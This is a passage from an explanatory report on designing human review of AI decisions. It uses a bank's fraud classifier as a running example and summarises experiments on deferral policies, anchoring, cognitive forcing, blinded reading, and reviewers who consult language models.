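Agarwal and colleagues tested the method in an online fact-checking experiment in 2024. In the first stage, 1,501 Americans each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia. They could search the web, and they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, could not search the web. People were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI's 73.3%, but on different statements. When the AI's estimate was 50%, people judged 62% of the statements correctly. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had followed the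 AI.

The researchers used the curve to predict the accuracy of five designs, then tested all five on 2,000 new participants. For designs that automated some statements, the results include the AI's accuracy on those statements.

| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI when confident, people otherwise | AI's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | Only the average for the statements they receive | 74.8% | 74.7% |
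| People | AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People | One of three probability levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People | Only the share of true statements | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the observed result. The best design beat the AI alone by 1.6 points, so human judgment did help. Almost all the benefit came from sending people the right statements, and showing them the AI's probability for each one made almost no difference.

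At the bank's prices, a gain of 1.6 points would be worth 8 per case. The best design sends about 45% of cases to people, which would cost about 4.5 per case, so review would pay for itself. Having people decide every case would not be worth the cost, because they were less accurate than the AI even when they saw the AI's probabilities.

The predictions assume that a person's accuracy depends only on x, regardless of how the AI arrived at it. This assumption typically fails when the person's information depends on the AI's. As an extreme example, suppose a person always has exactly the same evidence as the AI. If the AI reports 50% because the evidence is evenly balanced, the person can only guess and will be right 50% of the time. But if it reports 50% because it has mixed together cases where the evidence conclusively supports "yes" and cases where it conclusively supports "no", the person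 can see the answer in each case and will be right 100% of the time.

Amin and colleagues raise this as the main limit of the approach, because their own model is about overlapping information. The overlap was small in the fact-checking experiment, where the correlation between people's assessments and the AI's was 0.13 among true statements and 0.20 among false ones. Even so, the largest prediction error, which was for people who saw no AI probabilities, probably arose because the statements the AI was confident about were also easier for people. The method might do worse where people and machines read the same X-ray or the same transaction record.

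In a 2026 update, Agarwal and colleagues recalculated the best design for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, which was right on 86.4% of statements. The best design would send people 13.9% of the statements but raise accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. This assumes that people are equally accurate on statements given the same probability, whichever AI produced it. If the statements that are hard for a better AI are also harder for people, the gain would be even smaller.

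### Learning when to show the machine's advice

*Should I stay or should I show?* considers a narrower problem, in which a person always makes the decision and the system chooses only whether to show advice. For each case, it estimates the error rate with and without the advice. The value of showing the advice is how much it lowers the error rate. The best policy shows advice on the cases where this value is highest, up to any limit the organization sets, and never where it is negative.

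The system estimates the two error rates separately for each possible correct answer, because advice may help people recognize fraud but make them worse at recognizing legitimate messages. It then weights the results by how likely each answer is. The corrected rule similarly separates c from w.

In a test on 1,000 legitimate and fraudulent emails, people were right about 79% of the time without advice and 76% with it. Showing advice only on the 30% of emails where the system predicted it would help most raised accuracy to about 81%. Showing it on the emails with the most uncertain classifier predictions never beat showing none, so advice does not necessarily help with difficult cases.

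These figures come from decisions that people had already made with and without advice. The researchers then ran two live studies with 545 participants, comparing the learned policy with letting people ask for advice when they wanted it. On blurred or noisy photographs, the policy group was right 80% of the time and the group that chose when to ask was right 77% of the time. On emails, the figures were 82% and 83%, not a significant difference.

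People followed the advice on emails 96% of the time when they had asked for it, but only 85% of the time when the system volunteered it. If the second group had always followed the advice, they would have been 85% accurate. The benefit of showing advice can therefore depend on who chose to show it, and a bank that measures how its analysts respond to advice they request can't assume they will respond the same way to advice they didn't request.

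### How much evidence it takes to stop reviewing

The bank doesn't always need to estimate the reviewer's accuracy. At its prices, even perfect review costs more than it saves on any type of alert where the classifier's error rate is below 2%. For those alerts, the bank only has to establish that the error rate is that low.

*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) works out how many expert judgments such a decision requires. In its setting, one AI system proposes answers and another scores them. The organization releases an answer if its score passes a threshold within a set number of attempts, and otherwise sends the task to an expert. Higher scores don't guarantee fewer errors, so before using a threshold the organization has experts judge a sample of the answers it would release.

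A threshold passes the test if the sample contains so few errors that the result would be unlikely at the highest error rate the organization will tolerate. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, experts would have to find no errors in 59 answers, or at most one in 93. For a limit of 2%, they would need 149 answers with no errors. An organization that tests several thresholds at once needs stronger evidence for each, because testing more thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by luck.

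Cho and Sun prove that the number of judgments needed grows with the inverse square of how far the true error rate is below the limit, so halving that margin roughly quadruples the work. They also prove that no other procedure can avoid this growth, even with unlimited runs of the AI, because nobody can tell from the runs alone which answers an expert would reject. In their case study on questions about financial reports, the share of tasks that the method released without review rose from 2.5% to 24.2% as expert judgments accumulated. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong.

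The guarantee assumes the experts' judgments are correct. If experts tend to make the same mistakes as the AI, or anchor on the answers they are judging, the true error rate will be higher than the measured one. If they catch 67.5% of the AI's errors and never reject a correct answer, a measured error rate of 5% would mean a true rate of 7.4%. If they catch only 33.75%, the true rate would be 14.8%. Collecting more judgments of the same kind won't correct the underestimate.

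### When the usual model understates review

The usual model can also understate the value of review. In the fact-checking experiment, people who saw no AI probabilities were right on 61% of the statements that the AI considered probably false and 74% of those it considered probably true. People who saw a simple three-level signal were right on 73% and 78%. A model based on unaided accuracy would have underestimated their accuracy by 12 and 4 percentage points. But the AI alone would have been right on about 76% and 81%, so automation was still the better choice for those statements.

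People may also adapt to the mix of cases they receive. Agarwal and colleagues consider automating only the statements the AI thinks are true, which leaves people with a larger share of false ones. A model that assumes fixed behaviour predicts that people would be right on 61.2% of the remaining statements. Their own model predicts 65.3%, because people who know about the change would be more willing to answer "false". Nobody has tested either prediction. In the galaxy experiment by Pesenti and colleagues, people had no way to learn the true mix and adapted in the wrong direction.

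A deferral notice may raise accuracy by making people concentrate, as the results with wildlife photographs suggested, but the experiment with clinicians showed that this benefit is unreliable. In the fact-checking experiment, people who saw that the AI was unsure spent about as long on a statement as people who saw no probability, and they consulted outside sources slightly less often. A bank should count on extra attention only if it has measured that effect in its own queue.

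Private information can make a much larger difference. Suppose the bank tested its analysts on transaction records alone and found them wrong on 40% of the hard alerts, the same rate as the classifier. Its model would put the value of reviewing those 200 alerts at −2,000. In practice, the analysts can also phone customers. If this cut their error rate to 15%, they would prevent 50 errors, worth 25,000. Even if the calls raised the cost of a review from 10 to 40, the bank would save 17,000 overall.

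Finally, catching an error can lead to a repair. Suppose 10 of the classifier's 100 errors in each batch share a single cause, such as a misread currency field, and the bank's analysts catch only a third of errors. Reviewing the whole batch loses 2,125, as before, but the analysts have a 98% chance of catching at least one of the 10. If that leads the bank to fix the fault, it avoids 10 errors worth 5,000 in every later batch, even if it then stops reviewing. The usual model leaves this out because it values each case separately.

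This favors reviewing a sample rather than everything. Reviewing a random tenth of each batch would lose only about 210 per batch, and the chance of catching at least one of the 10 errors would be 29% in one batch and 82% over five. The bank would also have to check the overrides before using them to retrain the classifier. With a third of errors caught and 2% of right outputs changed to wrong ones, about 35% of the analysts' changes would be wrong, and the classifier would learn those mistakes.

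## Ways to make reviewers more independent, and what they cost

A bank can prevent anchoring by hiding the classifier's answer until its analysts have decided for themselves. But this won't help them spot a fraud that leaves no trace in the transaction record. To catch those frauds, the bank needs other evidence or other reviewers. Both kinds of change take time or money, and those that weaken the classifier's influence usually raise the wrong-override rate as well as the catch rate.

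### Recording a judgment first

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of recording a judgment before seeing an AI's output on 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. The radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. An AI estimated the probability of each finding and flagged those it put at 60% or higher. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded provisional decisions first, then saw the output and could revise them.

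Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start agreed with it on 91% of findings, compared with 89% for those who decided before seeing it. The difference was larger for findings that the AI flagged. Radiologists who saw the output from the start reported 71% of these, compared with 65% for those who decided first.

The first group was accurate on 91% of findings and the second on 90%, while the AI alone was accurate on 94%. Fogliato and colleagues also separately analyzed the findings on which they expected experts to disagree least. When the AI was right about these, radiologists who saw its output at once were right 96% of the time, and those who decided first were right 94% of the time. When the AI was wrong, they were right 62% and 66% of the time, respectively. Each finding is either present or absent, so deciding first raised the catch rate from 62% to 66% and the wrong-override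 rate from 4% to 6%.

These differences are small enough to be due to chance. If they are real, deciding first reduces total errors only when the machine is wrong in more than a third of cases. At the bank's error rate of 10%, analysts would catch 4 more errors per 1,000 alerts but change 18 more correct outputs to wrong ones.

Deciding first didn't noticeably slow the radiologists down. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, although individual speeds varied so much that the variation could have hidden a modest delay.

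The radiologists who decided first made little use of the AI afterwards. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 decisions, including about 5% of those where they had disagreed with it. In Agudo and colleagues' experiments, many people who had judged a case correctly gave a different answer after seeing the AI's wrong verdict. The radiologists may have resisted because they were experts, but the procedures also differed. The radiologists' own answers stood unless they changed them, while Agudo and colleagues' participants had to confirm or modify the AI's verdict. A bank that wants a reviewer's first judgment to count should probably let it stand unless the reviewer changes it.

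Reviewers who judge a case before seeing the AI's verdict can also miss out on good advice. In Agudo and colleagues' first experiment, the AI got two cases right. Of the people who saw its verdicts before judging, 63.2% judged both of those cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who judged first. The second experiment, which used clearer evidence and more cases, found no significant difference of this kind.

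Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, compared the two orders in a randomized trial with 70 physicians and a customized version of GPT-4. Physicians who consulted the AI from the start scored 85% on written cases. Those who answered first scored 75% before consulting it and 82% afterwards. The difference between 85% and 82% was not significant, but the physicians who started with the AI scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. They also took 57 seconds less per case, though that difference could be due to chance. The AI alone scored at least as high as either group, so its influence was mostly useful.

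Reviewers can also catch errors when they can see the machine's answer. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether cases met the requirements for a default judgment, which a court can issue when a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit. When they worked alone, they were less accurate than the AI on every requirement. When they saw its recommendations, they caught most of its mistakes, and they gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost by following wrong ones. Hiding the recommendations would have avoided that loss but given up the larger gain.

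### Making people think before they accept

Another approach, called cognitive forcing, interrupts people who might otherwise accept the machine's answer automatically. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three quarters of the time. Participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately in the ordinary designs, but in the forcing designs they had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

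On meals the AI got wrong, people found the right ingredient 49% of the time without AI, 8% with the ordinary designs and 27% with the forcing designs. Compared with working without AI, the ordinary designs reduced correct answers on these meals by about 84%, and the forcing designs reduced them by about 45%.

Forcing did not improve accuracy over all the meals, which was 57% with forcing and 56% with the ordinary designs. These averages imply that people were right less often with forcing on the meals the AI got right, about 67% of the time instead of 72%. The table compares this trade-off with the one in the veterinary experiment.

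| Design | Catch rate | Wrong-override rate |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays, output visible from the start | 62% | 4% |
| X-rays, provisional decision first | 66% | 6% |
| Meals, suggestion visible from the start | 8% | about 28% |
| Meals, forced reflection | 27% | about 33% |

If the rates for meals stayed the same, forcing would reduce errors only when the AI was wrong more than about 21% of the time. If the AI was wrong 10% of the time, forcing would add two to three errors per hundred meals. These estimates are rough because they depend on rounded averages, but they show why a large improvement in the catch rate isn't enough to justify forcing.

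The amount of time added depends on the design. If a five-minute fraud review costs the bank 10, a 30-second wait adds 1 to the cost of every review. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex than the ordinary ones, and those who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. If a bank lets analysts choose the screen they like most, they may therefore choose one that makes them less careful.

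In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested questions that people had to answer about an AI's plan before deciding whether to accept its draft of a document. The 214 participants were asked about the plan's assumptions, what would happen if a key step changed, both, or neither. The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and didn't increase mental effort. Asking both questions seemed to bring no further benefit and may have done harm. Participants nevertheless thought the "what if" question was more helpful.

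Forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, and they were least effective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research suggesting that forcing can make automation bias worse.

### Two people reading the same mammogram

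Anchoring can also affect a person who reviews another person's work. In European breast screening, two people normally read each mammogram, and if they disagree, a third person, the arbiter, decides. A second reader who can see the first reader's decision may anchor on it.

*Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* summarizes research that found that blinded readers, who don't know the other reader's decision, find more cancers than unblinded ones but also recall more women for further tests. Arbitration reduces recalls and causes few cancers to be missed. European guidelines make no recommendation on blinding, and British reporting systems let second readers see the first reader's decision.

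*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* measured what a blinded second reader added in part of the Dutch screening programme. The second reader raised the detection rate from 6.2 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000 screens and the recall rate from 3.0% to 3.6%. Finding one more cancer therefore took about 1,250 extra readings and seven or eight extra recalls. About 13% of the extra recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 21% of recalls under single reading. Because the study compared one reader with two, it can't show how much of the gain came from blinding.

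In 2009, *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* reported that hiding the first reader's report would have been too complex in the Dutch screening programme, so second readers tried not to look at it before deciding. The programme planned to introduce blinding when it changed from film to digital mammography. Hiding a report on a digital system should cost very little, but the programme still has to pay for the extra arbitration and recalls that result.

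### What blinding leaves untouched

Blinding can't recover a cancer that both readers would miss on their own. The same limit applies to the bank's easy and hard alerts, where analysts who don't see the classifier's answer still miss 32.5 of its 100 errors. If anchoring had halved their catches, blinding would raise the catch rate from 33.75% to 67.5%, but no further. The analysts would also be wrong on 67.5 of the alerts the classifier got right, so if their answers always replaced the classifier's, the bank would still have 100 errors.

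The bank therefore needs a good way to settle the 135 disagreements. Suppose it pays an arbiter 40 per disagreement to phone the customer and decide. The first readings cost 10,000 and the arbitration costs 5,400. If the arbiter is right 80% of the time, 27 of the disagreements still end in errors, and the 32.5 shared errors remain because they never reach the arbiter. The bank saves 4,850 after paying for both stages. It would lose money if the arbiter were right less than about 73% of the time.

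### Explanations and evidence

Explanations can make wrong AI outputs more persuasive, even though they are meant to help reviewers recognize them. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public made more mistakes in tutoring decisions when they saw a wrong AI suggestion than when they saw none. This was true whether the AI gave only an answer or also gave reasons or highlighted parts of the text. Professional knowledge helped somewhat. When the AI gave a wrong answer without reasons or highlighting, tutors were wrong 66.0% of the time and members of the public 75.5%.

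Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people often treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence instead of checking its content. People are more likely to check when checking is easy. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with a total of 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task unaided.

An analyst can quickly check an explanation such as "the delivery address is in a different country from the cardholder". If the explanation is "this payment resembles earlier frauds", the analyst would have to find those payments and compare them with this one, and may accept the answer without checking.

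In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind separated an AI's evidence from its answer. They built an AI that checks the accuracy of sentences written by language models. It searches the web, selects quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a judgment. They showed different parts of this output to different groups of online raters and compared the groups' accuracy on 280 sentences where the AI had low confidence.

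When the AI was right, raters who saw only the search results and quotations were 79.3% accurate, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When it was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were 84% to 86% accurate when it was right, but significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing raters only the evidence therefore helped without measurable harm, much as withholding predictions can help on deferred cases.

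The advantage disappeared with practice. In a later round, unaided raters were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round, and showing raters the evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the low-confidence sentences. Seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. A bank would therefore have to repeat its tests as analysts gained experience.

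A display can also show reviewers a few possible answers instead of one. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. The paper interprets the difference as over-reliance, but people did no worse with the two answers than without them. The difference did not appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers.

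### Choosing evidence, reviewers and models that differ

Jain and colleagues' raters used quotations that the AI had selected. This made checking easier but may have given the raters and the AI more information in common. If the AI's search missed the decisive source, raters who relied on its results could miss it too. A phone call to the customer costs a bank more than a list of the classifier's reasons, but the call can reveal errors that don't show up in the record.

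Taking the majority verdict of several reviewers removes some individual mistakes, but not the ones that most of them share. When Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from people who had seen the evidence, individual ratings of the 280 sentences were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict 84.5% of the time. Each rating took about four minutes, so five ratings of a sentence would take about 20 minutes.

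A bank could also look for analysts whose mistakes differ from the classifier's, even if they make more of them. Suppose a second analyst is wrong on 14% of alerts, compared with 10% for the first, but independently of the classifier. Shared errors fall from 32.5 to 14 per 1,000 alerts, but disagreements with the classifier rise from 135 to 212, which adds 3,080 to the cost of arbitration. If the arbiter is right 80% of the time, the bank avoids about three errors, worth 1,550, which is less than the added arbitration cost. If the arbiter is right 90% of the time, the bank avoids about 11 errors, worth 5,400, and the less accurate analyst becomes the better choice.

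Developers can instead change the model. According to Everett and colleagues, Wilder and co-authors trained a model in 2020 to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. They trained it to be most effective where human pathologists were weakest, and to learn when to consult them. Byun and Wilder argue that developers should train and evaluate language models for the information they add to human judgment. This requires cases with known outcomes, which they note are often expensive to obtain, whereas comparing a model's predictions with a person's is cheap.

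### Sampling the confident answers

Under deferral, nobody reviews the answers the machine is confident about, however independent the reviewers are. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, people rated the 280 low-confidence sentences and the AI decided the other 1,638. Their reported accuracies imply that the AI was wrong on about 111 of the first group and 125 of the second, so more than half of its errors were in answers people would never have checked.

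With evidence and majority voting, the combined system was right on 91.3% of the sentences. About three quarters of its remaining errors were in the AI's confident answers. Sending all the confident answers to unaided raters would have lowered accuracy, because the AI was right on about 92% of them and the raters' majority vote on about 82%.

A random sample can show how many such errors there are, and what they have in common, without the cost of reviewing everything. The sample needs a better check than ordinary review, which would miss many of the same errors. Suppose the bank phones the customer about 40 of the 800 easy alerts in each batch, at 40 per call. The calls cost 1,600 and find about one error on average, worth 500, with a 36% chance of finding none because the sample contains no errors. They are worthwhile only if what the bank learns over several batches helps it fix the classifier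 or send different alerts to its analysts.

### When reviewers consult a language model

A reviewer who can't see the machine's answer may still ask a language model for help. The model can improve the reviewer's answer, as it did on average in Everett and colleagues' trial, but its answer may depend on what the reviewer tells it.

Everett and colleagues instructed their AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer. They later compared 29 cases in which the AI had received that answer with 29 matched cases in which it had not. The AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of the first group and 3% of the second. The sample is small and the analysis was unplanned, but the gap is large. A physician who took the AI's agreement as confirmation would often have been counting their own opinion twice.

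Language models can also rely too much on another program's output. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models code to check for security flaws, along with notes from a program that analyses code. Notes that falsely reported a safety check as present lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. Notes that falsely reported a check as missing never significantly lowered accuracy, and the models contradicted them far more often.

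Changing the instructions did not reliably help. Liu and Gao had more success when they made a separate request to check each note against the code, then gave the model the notes that failed. When the assurances were false, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 percentage points. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance. The method requires more model calls but no extra time from a human reviewer.

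These experiments suggest that consulting a language model could make the bank's analysts' errors more like its classifier's, but neither tested this. If an analyst gives a language model an alert and the classifier's verdict of "legitimate", the model may accept the verdict, and the analyst may mistake the model's agreement for an independent opinion. Hiding the verdict from the model would prevent this, but the model might still miss the same frauds as the classifier. If several analysts used the same model, their mistakes could also become more alike, which would make a second analyst's review less valuable.

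Consulting a language model could raise or lower the analyst's catch rate. Suppose an analyst alone catches 67.5% of the classifier's errors and adopts a language model's answer on a random half of alerts. If the model catches 40% of those errors, the analyst's catch rate falls to about 54%. If it catches 80%, the rate rises to about 74%. The bank would need to test the language model on the classifier's errors, since the model's average accuracy wouldn't show how many of them it catches. The bank should also leave the analyst's and the classifier's answers out of the request, because telling a model to ignore an answer may not work.
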